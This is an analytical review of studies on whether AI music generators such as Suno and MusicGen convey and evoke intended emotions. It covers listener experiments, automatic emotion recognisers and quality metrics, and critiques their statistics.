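Students heard Suno's pieces as serene a quarter of the time, but almost never heard the human pieces that way. The prompts asked for a fast tempo and a major key, so at least some of Suno's music seems to have been much milder than intended. A 2026 study of Japanese pop had a similar result. Chen and Collins, as summarised by He and Sun, found that 101 listeners had difficulty telling AI-generated excerpts from human-composed ones but judged the human excerpts more emotionally intense.

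The test does not show whether Suno can produce three distinct grades of happiness (serenity, joy and ecstasy) on request, because every piece had the same target. To test this, researchers would have to request all three grades and check whether listeners could tell them apart. It is also unclear which grade was the target. The team scored "ecstasy" as the correct answer, but its list of the music and its description of the prompts both label the group "joy". If joy was the target, the human pieces scored 40% and Suno's 29%, compared with 33% for guessing.

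Similar emotions can also differ in more than intensity. Joy and ecstasy differ mainly in intensity, so a generator might convey the difference with a faster tempo and more volume. But tender regret is weaker than grief and also includes some warmth, which the answer sheet in the main test had no way to record.

### How far to trust the gap

The human-composed pieces were a demanding standard. For ecstasy, the team used Grieg, Haydn, Vivaldi's "Spring" and Beethoven's Seventh Symphony. The terror pieces included Bernard Herrmann's music for *Psycho*, written to frighten people. A generator whose music does worse than these pieces could still match the average working composer. To limit familiarity effects, the team kept only pieces that at least 27 of 30 similar students didn't recognise, which is surprising for "Spring".

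The two sets also differed in their instruments. The prompts given to Suno all asked for an orchestra, whereas three of the four human pieces for rage were solo piano works by Chopin and Rachmaninoff. Students may have been responding to hammered piano chords as much as to the composition. The list of pieces also contains apparent mistakes, crediting Liszt's *Dante Symphony* to Boris Tchaikovsky and Chopin's Ballade Op. 23 to Liszt, so readers can't be sure what the students heard.

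Four pieces per emotion is a very small sample of what Suno can do, and the effective sample may be even smaller because the team joined each set of four into a single track. The questionnaire included questions about each excerpt, but the published statistics match a calculation with one answer per student for the whole set. If students gave only one answer per set, one striking piece could have decided many of the answers, and there would be no way to tell which one from the results.

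A pre-test makes the low scores for Suno harder to understand. The team generated 80 pieces and kept 16, partly on the ratings of three music students. Thirty other students from the same population then heard the 16 pieces and chose from the same eight answers. For every piece, at least 80% chose the intended emotion. In the main experiment, only 42% recognised ecstasy. If a piece's true recognition rate were 42%, the chance of 24 or more correct answers out of 30 would be less than 1 in 30,000, so something other than luck must have changed between the two tests. The pieces may have scored lower because they were played as a joined track, or because they sounded weaker alongside famous classical works. Qi and colleagues don't explain the difference.

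The selection probably favoured Suno, since the team rejected four out of five of its pieces. The team chose the human-composed pieces with advice from music specialists but ran no equivalent pre-test for emotion on them. An unselected sample of Suno's output would probably have done worse.

Qi and colleagues also used the wrong statistical test, though this turns out to matter little. Their chi-square test assumes that every answer comes from a different person, but the same students judged both sets. McNemar's test handles this by counting only the students who got one set right and the other wrong. If *b* students recognised the emotion only in the human set, and *c* students only in Suno's, the statistic is:

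χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. For rage, the published percentages mean that 222 students got the human set right and 150 got Suno's right, so *b* − *c* is 72. The paper doesn't give *b* and *c* separately, but with 283 students their sum can't exceed 194. The statistic is therefore at least 72² / 194, or about 26.7. By the same reasoning, it is at least 13.9 for ecstasy and 9.1 for terror, so all three differences are significant. For grief, *b* − *c* is 12 and the sum could be anything from 12 to 56, so the statistic is between 2.6 and 12. The paper reports no significant difference for grief, but the right test might find one.

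These calculations show that other students would probably hear the same differences in the same recordings, but not that four other pieces from Suno would give the same result.

### Why the studies disagree about arousal

Go and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both found that high-arousal emotions come across better. Qi and colleagues found the best recognition for grief, which they class as low in arousal, and suggest that generators may capture low-arousal emotions more readily. The raw percentages aren't comparable, because guessing succeeds more often with four answers than with eight. A common adjustment is:

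adjusted score = (*p* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

Here *p* is the share of correct answers and *g* is the share expected from guessing. The result is 0% for pure guessing and 100% for perfect recognition.

| Intended emotion | Study | Correct | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energetic | Gao and colleagues | 87% | 83% |
| Distressed | Gao and colleagues | 54% | 39% |
| Peaceful | Gao and colleagues | 52% | 35% |
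| Sluggish | Gao and colleagues | 26% | 2% |
| Grief | Qi and colleagues | 88% | 86% |
| Rage | Qi and colleagues | 53% | 46% |
| Terror | Qi and colleagues | 47% | 39% |
| Ecstasy | Qi and colleagues | 42% | 34% |

The adjustment doesn't remove the disagreement. Neither of the two best-recognised emotions had a close alternative on the answer sheet. "Energetic" was the only word for pleasant, lively music in the study by Gao and colleagues. "Grief" was the only word for slow, sorrowful music on the emotion wheel, so a student who heard nostalgia, loneliness or tender regret would probably have chosen it too. The other emotions had closer alternatives. Ecstasy was close to amazement and admiration, and rage to terror and loathing. A drowsy piece could easily suit both "sluggish" and "peaceful".

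This explanation also fits the human-composed music. Students recognised grief in 92% of cases and the other emotions in 64 to 78%, so grief was easier on this form whoever wrote the music. Its high score leaves little room for a gap between human and AI. The odds of a correct answer (correct answers divided by wrong ones) were lower for Suno's pieces than for the human pieces by 38% for grief, 50% for terror, 58% for ecstasy and 69% for rage. The gap for grief looks much less negligible on this measure. When Qi and colleagues tested whether the gap varied by emotion, only rage differed significantly from grief, and allowing for such variation barely improved their statistical model.

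In *AImoclips*, much of the accuracy advantage of high-arousal emotions arises because their targets are closer to the arousal scale's midpoint of 5. The targets are about 6.1 for "happy" and "energetic", and average about 2.3 for "relaxed", "calm" and "tranquil". Listeners' ratings averaged 5.7 for the happy group's clips and 3.4 for the calm group's. Listeners therefore heard the calm clips as quite clearly calm and the happy clips as only mildly activated, even though the calm clips count as less accurate.

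The choice of emotion words also matters. A study that used grief and peacefulness as its low-arousal emotions might reach a different conclusion from one that used sluggishness and dullness, because grief is an intense emotion with well-known musical signs, and composers don't often set out to express sluggishness.

Studies also disagree on whether arousal comes across better than valence. Go and colleagues found that it does. *How Well Do Generative Music Models Follow Emotion Conditioning?* reports the reverse for open models, but its emotion estimates came from a program, not listeners.

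These results don't support a general rule that generators convey either lively or quiet emotions better. A quiet emotion seems to come across well when listeners have only one plausible name for it, and poorly when they must distinguish it from another quiet emotion. Requests for fine-grained feelings require that distinction.

### Newer generators

All of these results concern generators that companies have since replaced. Qi and colleagues published in July 2026 but used Suno V3, which dates from spring 2024. *AImoclips* used Suno v4.5, from May 2025. No published listening test appears to have measured how well people recognise intended emotions in music from Suno v6 or Lyria 3.5.

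When developers run listening tests on new models, they usually want to find out which music people prefer. *ACE-Step 1.5* (2026) describes blind comparisons in which people heard two tracks made from the same prompt and chose between them. A ranking calculated from many such votes put the model between Suno v4.5 and Suno v5. A voter may well choose the better-sounding track even if it is too cheerful for the prompt, so a higher rank doesn't show that the model conveys emotion more accurately. In *AImoclips*, the commercial systems sounded better, but their music was more pleasant than it should have been.

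The newer systems may well have improved, since they follow longer instructions and let users revise single sections. Go and colleagues have released their clips and ratings, so a direct comparison would be fairly easy. Researchers could give Suno v6 the same 12 words and play its clips to new listeners, mixed in with the old clips from v4.5.

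## What automatic scoring can and cannot show

For *AImoclips*, 111 people rated about a thousand clips. A music emotion recognition model, which predicts listeners' emotion ratings from audio, can score far more clips without listeners. Some researchers therefore use one to check whether a generator's music expresses the emotion they asked for.

### How a program learns to rate emotion

Recognition models learn from recordings that people have rated. *Developing a benchmark for emotional analysis of music* (Aljanaki, Yang and Soleymani, 2017) describes one widely used collection, DEAM, which contains 1,802 songs and excerpts of mostly Western popular music. At least ten online workers rated the valence and arousal of most excerpts on nine-point scales, and the researchers averaged their ratings. The workers also rated the music from moment to moment, but they agreed poorly on those ratings.

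Kang and Herremans (2025), in *Towards Unified Music Emotion Recognition across Dimensional and Categorical Models*, trained a recogniser called Music2Emo on DEAM and two similar collections. It converts a recording into numbers that describe its sound, chords and key, and a neural network uses these to predict valence and arousal. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error:

error = (*v* − *v̂*)² + (*a* − *â*)²

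Here *v* and *a* are the average ratings, and *v̂* and *â* are the predictions. Once trained, the network can predict ratings for any recording, including a generated one.

Because the recogniser is trained on average ratings, a piece that half the listeners find tender and half find bleak is labelled neutral. Training it to minimise squared error also favours predictions near the middle. If a recording's valence is equally likely to be 3 or 7, predicting 5 gives a squared error of 4, whereas predicting 3 or 7 gives 8 on average. The recogniser may therefore rate music as more neutral than listeners do.

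### Why the usual quality scores miss emotion

Developers more often report the Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), which compares a set of generated clips with a set of real recordings. As *InvFlowFD* (2026) explains, a program turns each clip into a list of numbers and fits a bell-shaped distribution to each set. FAD is the distance between the two distributions:

FAD = |*μ*₁ − *μ*₂|² + tr(*Σ*₁ + *Σ*₂ − 2√(*Σ*₁*Σ*₂))

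The *μ*s are the sets' averages, the *Σ*s describe how the numbers vary together, and tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. The prompts don't appear in the formula. Suppose a generator answered every request for happy music with a sad piece, and vice versa. Its clips could, as a set, be the same as those of a generator that got every request right, and the two would then have the same FAD.

Text-audio similarity measures how well a clip matches its prompt. A model such as CLAP converts each into a vector, or list of numbers, and measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. But the prompt usually describes instruments and genre as well as mood, so a clip that includes the requested piano can still score well even if it conveys the wrong feeling.

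In *MQAScore*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested mood separately. Musically trained annotators chose which of two moods suited a clip. One mood came from the clip's caption, and a language model picked the other as the most distant alternative. CLAP agreed with the annotators 54.5% of the time and MuQ-MuLan, a similar model, 43.2%. Guessing would get 50%, and the percentages suggest a sample of only 44 pairs, which is too small to distinguish either score from guessing. Three audio-language models, which answer questions about a recording, agreed with the annotators 86 to 89% of the time.

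That result is promising, but such models can answer partly from the wording. Cheng and Lerch (2026), in *Don't CLAP*, tested whether an older audio-language model could distinguish a recording's caption from an altered version. It was right 64% of the time without the recording and 68% with it. Lee and colleagues used newer models but didn't test them without audio.

Cheng and Lerch also made pairs of recordings that differed only in which of two instruments entered first. Five models, including CLAP, matched captions to these recordings correctly 50 to 54% of the time, about the same as guessing. If the same weakness applies to feelings, "relief giving way to regret" and "regret giving way to relief" would get nearly the same score for any piece.

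### A test on 1,000 tracks

In *How Well Do Generative Music Models Follow Emotion Conditioning?* (August 2026), Morteza Heydari used Music2Emo to measure emotion directly. He took 1,000 thirty-second tracks from ten genres. One program described each track in words, and Music2Emo estimated its valence and arousal and gave it three emotion tags. For example, it tagged a gritty electric blues track "upbeat", "funny" and "love". GPT-4 then combined the description and the tags into a prompt.

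Three open models (Stable Audio Open 1.0, MusicGen and InspireMusic) generated music from the prompts. MusicGen and InspireMusic also generated music from the original tracks, without any text. Music2Emo then rated the results, and Heydari calculated how far each one was from its source on the valence–arousal plane:

distance = √((*v*ₛ − *v*ₒ)² + (*a*ₛ − *a*ₒ)²)

The subscripts stand for source and output. Valence and arousal each run from 1 to 9. Suppose Music2Emo gives a source track a valence of 6.2 and an arousal of 4.0, and gives the generated piece 5.6 and 5.2. The differences are 0.6 and 1.2, so the distance is √(0.36 + 1.44), or about 1.34. In the table, "error" means the average absolute difference.

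| Generator and input | Mean distance | Valence error | Arousal error | Valence correlation | Arousal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen, text | 1.362 | 0.744 | 0.983 | 0.519 | 0.666 |
| InspireMusic, text | 1.367 | 0.825 | 0.953 | 0.441 | 0.613 |
| Stable Audio Open, text | 1.714 | 0.821 | 1.384 | 0.465 | 0.659 |
| MusicGen, audio | 1.804 | 0.966 | 1.416 | 0.254 | 0.311 |
| InspireMusic, audio | 2.101 | 1.223 | 1.563 | 0.031 | −0.017 |

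It is hard to say whether MusicGen's distance of 1.362 with text is good, because the study has no baseline, such as the distance between each source and a randomly chosen output. InspireMusic's audio results provide a rough one. Their valence and arousal had almost no relation to those of the source tracks, yet their mean distance was only 2.101. MusicGen's distance with text was about a third smaller.

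Text prompts brought the generated music closer to the source than audio prompts did for 67% of tracks with InspireMusic and 65% with MusicGen. The MusicGen comparison is uneven because the version that accepts audio uses only a record of which notes are sounding, without most of the track's timbre and loudness. Heydari didn't test prompts without emotion tags, so the tags may have contributed less than the musical descriptions.

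### One recogniser on both sides

Music2Emo produced both the target ratings and the ratings of the generated music, so its errors can cancel out. For example, listeners might rate the valence of a joyful blues track with a distorted guitar at 7, while Music2Emo rates it at 4 because it has learned to associate distortion with unpleasant music. If the prompt mentions the distorted guitar, the generator might produce a gloomy piece that has one, which both listeners and Music2Emo rate at 4. The measured valence error would then be zero, although listeners would rate the two pieces three points apart.

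The tags make the problem worse because if Music2Emo wrongly tags a joyful track "dark", the generator scores better by making dark music. But the recogniser's mistakes can also lower a score. If it misjudges the source in one direction and the output in the other, the scoring will show a difference that listeners wouldn't hear. Heydari acknowledges that the results show consistency within one recogniser and recommends adding human listeners.

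Mei and colleagues used both an automatic recogniser and student listeners in their LARA-Gen experiment. The generator matched its arousal targets about equally well by both measures, but its match for valence was clearly weaker in the students' ratings than in the recogniser's scores. The students rated far fewer clips, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that automatic scoring can assess arousal fairly well while overstating how well a generator matches its valence targets.

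### Small errors and weak correlations

Heydari concludes that generators preserve valence more reliably than arousal, because valence had the smaller error in all five configurations. But arousal had the higher correlation in the four configurations where the output clearly followed the source. Four invented tracks show how valence can have both a smaller error and a lower correlation.

| Track | Source valence | Output valence | Source arousal | Output arousal |
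|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 8 | 7 |

Error measures how far the output is from the target, while correlation measures whether the output rises and falls with the target. Every valence score is off by 0.5, and the correlation is 0.6 because the generator put tracks 1 and 2 in the wrong order, and tracks 3 and 4 too. Every arousal score is off by a full point, but always in the same direction, so the correlation is 1 because a constant shift doesn't affect it.

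The size of the error also depends on the spread of the targets. If all the source tracks have a valence close to 5, a generator that ignores its prompts and always makes neutral music will have a small valence error. Eerola and Anderson (2026) point out in *A Meta-Analysis of Music Emotion Recognition Studies* that errors can't be converted into a relative measure of accuracy unless the variance of the data is known. Heydari doesn't report the variances, so a narrower range of valence in the source tracks could explain the smaller error.

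In Heydari's results, Stable Audio Open and MusicGen had almost the same arousal correlation with text, but Stable Audio Open's arousal error was 41% larger. Its music probably followed the differences in arousal between tracks about as well as MusicGen's did, but was too calm or too energetic overall, or varied too much or too little.

In *AImoclips*, the generated music conveyed arousal to human listeners better than valence. Heydari's correlations were also higher for arousal, although the errors were smaller for valence. The correlation matters more to someone who wants a generator to make one piece sound more pleasant than another on request. But recognisers are also worse at judging valence than arousal, so some of the weakness in valence may come from Music2Emo rather than the generators.

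### How accurate recognisers are

Eerola and Anderson took the best model from each of 22 studies published between 2014 and 2024. On average, the models' predictions correlated with listeners' ratings at 0.67 for valence and 0.81 for arousal, so they accounted for about 45% and 66% of the variation. A 2013 review had found 0.51 and 0.83, so only valence prediction had improved. Some newer recognisers do better, such as one used in *Sectional Structure and Emotional Dynamics in Chinese Pop Songs* (2026), which reached 0.80 and 0.86 on music it had not been trained on.

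Accuracy can fall sharply on unfamiliar music. Dai, Tan and Yang (2026), in *Predicting Music Valence and Arousal via Textual and Multimodal In-Context Learning*, tested several systems on 60 Western pop songs that 40 people each had rated in a laboratory. They used this measure:

*R*² = 1 − (squared errors of the model) / (squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does worse than guessing the average scores below 0.

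| System and test music | Valence *R*² | Arousal *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| Music2Emo, DEAM | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Music2Emo, the 60 pop songs | −0.44 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 with 80 examples, the 60 pop songs | 0.43 | 0.87 |

On the new songs, Music2Emo's squared errors for valence were 44% larger than if it had guessed the average every time. This is less damaging to Heydari's study than it looks, because *R*², which is based on this comparison, also penalises a recogniser that rates every song too high by the same amount. That error cancels out when the recogniser rates both source and output. Still, Heydari's source tracks came from outside Music2Emo's training collections, and the generated clips were even less like the recordings it was trained on.

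GPT-5 did much better when Dai and colleagues gave it a small recogniser's first estimate, the lyrics, an automatic description of the sound, and 80 Chinese pop songs with known ratings. Without any of this help, its valence score was −0.80. Larger language models generally did better in the study, so current models may well exceed these figures.

### Telling similar feelings apart

In principle, tags could distinguish feelings with the same valence and arousal. Music2Emo chooses from 56 mood and theme tags, but its average precision was 0.154. This means that about 15% of the tracks it selected for a tag had that tag, averaged over the tags and over stricter and looser cut-offs. Random selection would do much worse, since most tags apply to few tracks, and some of the other selected tracks may have suited the tag even though people hadn't applied it. Heydari's prompts used these tags despite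 the low precision.

High accuracy at sorting music into emotion categories shows little about how expressive the music is, because the categories are few. The classification studies that Eerola and Anderson reviewed used between two and eight, often just happy, sad, nervous and calm.

Audio-language models got their good results on a test that replaced each mood with its opposite. Lee and colleagues also replaced each mood with its closest alternative, but they treated the two as synonyms and wanted the score to stay almost the same. A program that could tell tender regret from plain sadness might therefore look less reliable than one that couldn't.

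The most direct evidence on small differences comes from an older study, *Are we describing the same sound?* (Peter, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023). It used 45 recordings of famous pianists playing nine excerpts, so several recordings had the same notes and differed only in the performance. Listeners had described each recording's character in their own words. The researchers checked whether recordings that CLAP placed close together were also ones listeners had described in similar words. The match was poor, and in several comparisons no better than chance. Peter and colleagues suspect that CLAP's audio side captures little more than "classical solo piano". Newer models may detect more, but Lee and colleagues' test wouldn't show it.

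### What a good score licenses

A short distance in Heydari's test means that one emotion recogniser gave similar ratings to the source and the output. This is reasonable evidence that listeners would hear a similar level of energy, because recognisers predict arousal fairly well even for unfamiliar music. It is weak evidence about valence until someone has compared the recogniser with listeners on the same kind of generated music. It is hardly evidence that the music conveys the relief and regret of the woman who resigned, since a bland, quiet piece could get the same arousal and valence scores.

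A very bad score can be more informative than a good one. InspireMusic's audio results had an arousal correlation of about zero, and Music2Emo is accurate enough on arousal that this probably reflects a real failure to carry over the energy of the source tracks. Developers can use a recogniser to screen out failures like this, then have listeners judge only the clips that pass.

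## Comparisons of what listeners feel

Listeners can agree that a clip sounds calm without becoming calmer. To learn what AI music makes people feel, researchers have to ask them how they feel or measure their physical responses as they listen. Several teams have done this since 2024, and some also played music by human composers for comparison.

### The same brief for Suno and a composer

Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2026), in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, gave the same two written briefs to Suno and to a producer at Myndstream, a wellness music company. One brief was for a relaxing piece to relieve anxiety, with soft piano and ambient synthesisers, and the other was for an invigorating piece to lift the listener's mood, with electronic drums and a lively tempo. The producer and the researcher operating Suno had no access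 to each other's music. The researcher used unedited tracks from Suno's first round of results. The Suno version was probably V3.5, the newest when the experiment ran in September 2024.

The 152 participants heard all four one-minute instrumental tracks online. After each track, they filled in the Geneva Music-Induced Affect Checklist (GEMIAC), which builds on GEMS and covers a wider range of feelings. After each pair, they chose which track they preferred and which more effectively conveyed the intended emotion. The researchers truthfully told a third of the participants which tracks were AI-generated, misled another third, and told the rest nothing.

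Participants judged the human track more effective in 58.9% of cases and the AI track in 33.9%, but they preferred AI music slightly more often than human music (51.2% to 43.1%). The counts in a preprint of the study, *Exploring Listeners' Perceptions of AI-Generated and Human-Composed Music for Functional Emotional Applications* (Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri, 2025), show that these totals combine two very different results.

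| Pair | Preferred AI | Preferred human | AI more effective | Human more effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 92 | 49 | 69 | 69 |
| Upbeat | 64 | 83 | 34 | 110 |

The calm tracks tied on effectiveness, so the human-made music's lead on that measure came entirely from the upbeat pair, while the AI music's lead in preference came entirely from the calm pair.

It is also unclear whether "effective" means that listeners felt the emotion. MIT Media Lab's *What listeners feel vs what they say* describes the human pieces as more effective at eliciting the target states, and the paper uses similar language. But a listener can say which track better conveyed energy without feeling energetic, so the question may have measured expressed emotion.

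The checklist is better evidence about felt emotion, and it shows a smaller difference. Human and AI music produced broadly the same kinds of feeling. The calm tracks made people feel mainly "relaxed, peaceful" (average score 3.32), then "full of tenderness, warmhearted" (2.70) and "moved, touched" (2.48). The upbeat tracks scored highest for "energetic, lively" (2.98). According to the preprint, the human upbeat track scored significantly higher than Suno's for "energetic, lively" among listeners who had true labels or none, but not among those with false labels. The human and AI calm tracks didn't differ significantly on "relaxed, peaceful".

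The preprint's abstract reports "no significant differences in emotional response", although the results section includes the difference in energy. The final version corrects this by reporting higher scores for human music in specific cases.

The preprint's abstract also states that listeners were significantly more likely to prefer AI music. Its tables contain 156 choices for AI music and 132 for human music. If every choice were independent, the test statistic would be (156 − 132)² / 288 = 2.0, well below the 3.84 needed for significance. There is stronger evidence that listeners answered the two questions differently. In the preprint's final analysis, the odds of choosing the AI track were about half as high for effectiveness as for preference.

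### Liking a track and finding it effective

People may like a track for reasons unrelated to its purpose. Someone could enjoy the gentler of two upbeat tracks but think the other would be better at waking her up. In the group without labels, 20 people preferred Suno's upbeat track, but 13 of them judged the human-made one more effective.

Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri emphasise an asymmetry in these answers. When participants preferred the human track, they also judged it more effective 89% of the time, but when they preferred the AI track, they judged it more effective only 54.8% of the time. Much of this gap follows from the overall result, because participants found the human track more effective in 59% of all cases and the AI track in 34%. Even so, participants judged each kind of track more effective far more often when they preferred it than they did overall.

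Nearly everyone in the unlabelled group who preferred Suno's calm track thought a person had composed it. That belief may have made them like the track more, or they may have liked it first and assumed that the better track must be the human one.

The distinction matters to developers who use listeners' votes to improve generators. Training on these votes could make tracks more pleasant without making them better at calming or energising anyone. The track that the woman who resigned likes most on first hearing may not be the one that helps her feel relieved.

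The experiment provides little evidence that any of the tracks changed people's anxiety. Participants completed a standard anxiety questionnaire before and after listening, and scores fell for 74 of them, rose for 50 and stayed the same for 28. Everyone heard both kinds of music in between, so these changes can't be linked to either kind. They also can't be linked to music in general, because there was no comparison group that heard none. Some people might have relaxed because they had settled into the task.

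### What one track can support

There was only one track for each combination of source and mood. With 152 listeners, the researchers could measure responses to those four recordings fairly precisely, but more listeners wouldn't have told them much more about Suno. The uncertainty in a comparison between two sources is roughly:

uncertainty = √(2*σ*ₜ²/*m* + 2*σ*ₗ²/*n*)

Here *σ*ₜ is how much average ratings vary between tracks from one source, *σ*ₗ is the random variation in single ratings, *m* is the number of tracks per source and *n* is the number of ratings per source. Suppose *σ*ₜ is 0.5 points and *σ*ₗ is 1 point. With one track and 152 ratings per source, the uncertainty is 0.72 points. Ten times as many ratings would reduce it only to 0.71, whereas spreading the 152 ratings over 20 tracks would reduce it to 0.20.

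Even if Suno and Myndstream made equally effective upbeat music on average, one track in any pair would probably be better, and half the time it would be the human one. The brief for the upbeat tracks specified only "a lively tempo", so one may have been faster than the other, and tempo alone can affect how energetic music sounds. Myndstream may also have had an advantage, since its head of music wrote the briefs in the style he uses for human composers and Ray Chaudhuri works for the company.

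The upbeat pair is only one example, but it is enough to show that preference and effectiveness can diverge.

### The same videos with three soundtracks

Fišer, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez (2025), in *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media*, used more music and added bodily measures. They took 14 video excerpts of up to 23 seconds, including a wildlife documentary, an ice-cream advertisement and a scene of a boy handling an axe dangerously. Ten people watched the excerpts in silence, rated their emotion and suggested words for the content and a suitable soundtrack. The researchers used these answers to prepare three soundtracks for each video:

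- human-composed film music, which GPT-4 selected from a database of 110 excerpts by matching their emotion ratings to the video's
- music from Stable Audio with a detailed prompt, based on the video's content, mood and suggested style
- music from Stable Audio with a simple prompt, based only on emotion ratings

Between March and May 2024, 88 people watched all 14 videos, each with only one kind of soundtrack. An eye tracker recorded their pupils and blinks, and a sensor measured their skin's impedance, which is its resistance to a small electric current. Skin conducts better when people are aroused, so higher impedance suggests lower arousal.

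| Average measurement | Human film music | AI, detailed prompt | AI, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil diameter (mm) | 4.20 | 4.37 | 4.31 |
| Blinks per minute | 14.1 | 16.8 | 11.6 |
| Skin impedance (thousand ohms) | 345 | 439 | 287 |
| Reported valence (1–9) | 5.44 | 5.39 | 5.48 |
| Reported arousal (1–9) | 4.93 | 5.40 | 5.56 |
| Fit with video (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.76 | 3.43 |
| Familiarity of music (1–5) | 3.31 | 3.13 | 3.00 |

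Fišer and colleagues report that viewers of videos with either version of AI music had significantly wider pupils and rated their arousal higher than viewers of videos with human music. Blink rates differed significantly only between the two AI versions. Skin impedance was significantly higher with the AI music made from a detailed prompt than with the other two versions. Viewers found the detailed-prompt music the best fit for the videos and the human music the most familiar.

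The measures of arousal contradict each other. Viewers' pupils and ratings suggest more arousal for both the detailed-prompt and simple-prompt music than for the human music. Skin measurements suggest less arousal for the detailed-prompt music and show no significant difference for the simple-prompt music.

Valence hardly differed between the three versions, but this doesn't show that the soundtracks conveyed or produced emotion equally well. A viewer watching someone cover bruises with make-up will probably report something unpleasant whatever the music. The main experiment had no silent version, so it can't rule out that the soundtracks had almost no effect on valence. Viewers also chose one of five emotions for each video, and the share who chose the same one was similar for all three soundtracks, at 70 to 74%. Fišer and colleagues conclude that the perceived emotion did not differ, but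 similar shares don't show that the groups chose the same emotion. For example, 70% of one group could have chosen fear while 70% of another chose sadness.

The comparison wasn't quite fair to human composers either. The detailed prompts described what happened in the videos, whereas the human music came from other films and GPT-4 matched it to them only by emotion. A composer writing for these scenes might have written music that fit them better.

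### What a wider pupil means

Pupils widen when people are emotionally aroused, but also when they concentrate, encounter something new or look at something darker. All three groups saw the same videos, which helps control for light, though the music could still have drawn their eyes to different parts of the picture. The AI music was less familiar, and Fišer and colleagues favour the explanation that viewers were making more effort to process it.

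Fišer and colleagues take the lack of a difference in blinking between human and AI music as a sign that AI music places no extra load on viewers, which is hard to reconcile with their interpretation of the pupil results. Blinking is also ambiguous, because frequent blinks can indicate either aversion or relaxation. The researchers acknowledge that their bodily results may be ambiguous.

There may not even be a difference in pupil size to explain. He and Sun list this as an experiment in which the same people experienced every condition, but each soundtrack had a separate group of 29 or 30 viewers. Some people simply have larger pupils than others. The published standard deviations are 6 to 7 mm, which is impossible for human pupils and probably the result of a misplaced decimal point. If the real figure is about 0.6 mm, and mostly reflects differences between people, the typical chance difference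 between two groups of 29 would be:

√(0.6²/29 + 0.6²/29) ≈ 0.16 mm

The AI groups' pupils were 0.18 and 0.12 mm wider than those of the human-music group, differences that random assignment alone could easily have produced. Skin impedance differed by 94,000 ohms between the human-music and detailed-prompt groups, less than the difference of about 109,000 ohms that chance would typically produce.

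The paper nevertheless reports very small *p*-values. Its test statistics for pupils and arousal ratings are close to what one would get by counting every video watched as a separate person, which would turn 29 viewers into about 400. A better analysis would compare each viewer's pupils with their own baseline and account for the similarity between the 14 measurements of each person.

Press coverage often left out these complications. The title of AlphaGalileo's *AI-Generated Music Can Move Us More than Human-Composed Music* is wrong if "move" has its usual meaning. Viewers reported feeling more activated, which could mean they were moved, irritated or startled. Nobody asked them whether the music had moved them, and they didn't report more pleasant feelings. The Brighter Side of News' *Human vs AI Music* quotes Fišer's more cautious remark that AI music may take more effort to decode. PsyPost's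 *Scientists discover our bodies react differently to AI-generated music* is more careful and reports both the unchanged valence and the skin result that points to lower arousal.

### More intense, though hard to identify

In Chen and Collins's study of Japanese pop, the 101 listeners judged the human music more intense than the AI music, although they had difficulty identifying which music was human. According to He and Sun, the study used both vocal and instrumental excerpts.

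This combination makes it unlikely that prejudice against AI explains the whole gap. Suppose that believing a song is human raises its intensity rating by *d* points, and that listeners identify the source correctly with probability *q*, whether the song is human or AI-generated. Their beliefs would then create a gap between human and AI songs of:

gap = *d* × (2*q* − 1)

If listeners correctly identify whether an excerpt is AI-generated 55% of the time, only a tenth of the effect of their beliefs about its source appears in the comparison between AI and human music. A one-point effect would produce a gap of 0.1 points. If the gap is larger, something audible in the excerpts probably accounts for the rest.

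The reason for the difference is unclear because the study used different songs for each source. The human songs may have had more expressive singing, better mixing or stronger melodies. People can also judge a song intense without feeling much themselves. The result therefore doesn't directly conflict with that of Fišer and colleagues, whose viewers rated their own arousal while watching videos set to instrumental music from a different generator.

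### AI music made to produce a mood

*Wearable Music2Emotion* (Zhao, Yi et al., 2025) examined whether AI music can produce a chosen mood, but did not compare it with human music. The researchers used MusicGen to make 236 clips for the four quadrants of the valence–arousal plane, with prompts that combined mood words, instruments and a setting such as a party or a quiet evening. They discarded 79 clips with technical flaws, such as sudden noise or long silences. Ten people rated the remaining 157, and the researchers kept the 101 that best matched the intended quadrant.

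The study began with 20 listeners and later expanded to 44. Each wore a headband that recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG) and used near-infrared light to track blood oxygen near the front of the brain (fNIRS). They listened with their eyes closed to 30-second clips, each played twice, and rated their valence, arousal and liking after each one.

Most ratings fell in the intended quadrant. This shows that selected clips from an early open model can produce a broad mood, at least by listeners' own accounts, but the procedure made this result easier to get. The researchers had already discarded more than half of the original clips. Listeners also heard five clips with the same target in a row, so a mood could build from clip to clip, and they could have guessed the intended mood.

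Pleasant, calm feelings were the hardest to produce, because some of those clips left people more aroused than intended. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers have had the same difficulty with pictures and other sounds, so the generator may not be the cause. Their looser selection rule for these clips may also have contributed. They required pleasant, energetic clips to be rated within about 2.8 points of the ideal corner of the scale, but allowed pleasant, calm clips to be up to 5 points away, provided they fell in the right quadrant, because the ratings were more scattered. A barely pleasant and not especially calm clip, with a valence of 6 and an arousal of 5, would have qualified.

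Listeners tended to like clips more when the music felt more pleasant, with a correlation of 0.60 between liking and valence. Liking had almost no relation to arousal. Unpleasant music could therefore be effective and still lose a popularity vote, which is another reason preference and effectiveness can differ.

### Short clips and broad targets

Except for the songs in the Japanese pop study, the music in these experiments lasted a minute or less. A piece that short can startle or relax listeners, and perhaps remind them of something, but it has little time to set up an expectation and slowly overturn it.

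The targets were also broad. "Calm" and "upbeat" differ in almost every cue that listeners use, as do opposite quadrants of the plane. None of the researchers asked a generator for a mixed feeling, such as relief with regret, and then checked whether listeners felt both. GEMIAC is the closest to a suitable form because it lists tenderness, sadness and being moved separately. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri could have used it to compare subtler feelings, but they requested only relaxation and joy in their briefs.

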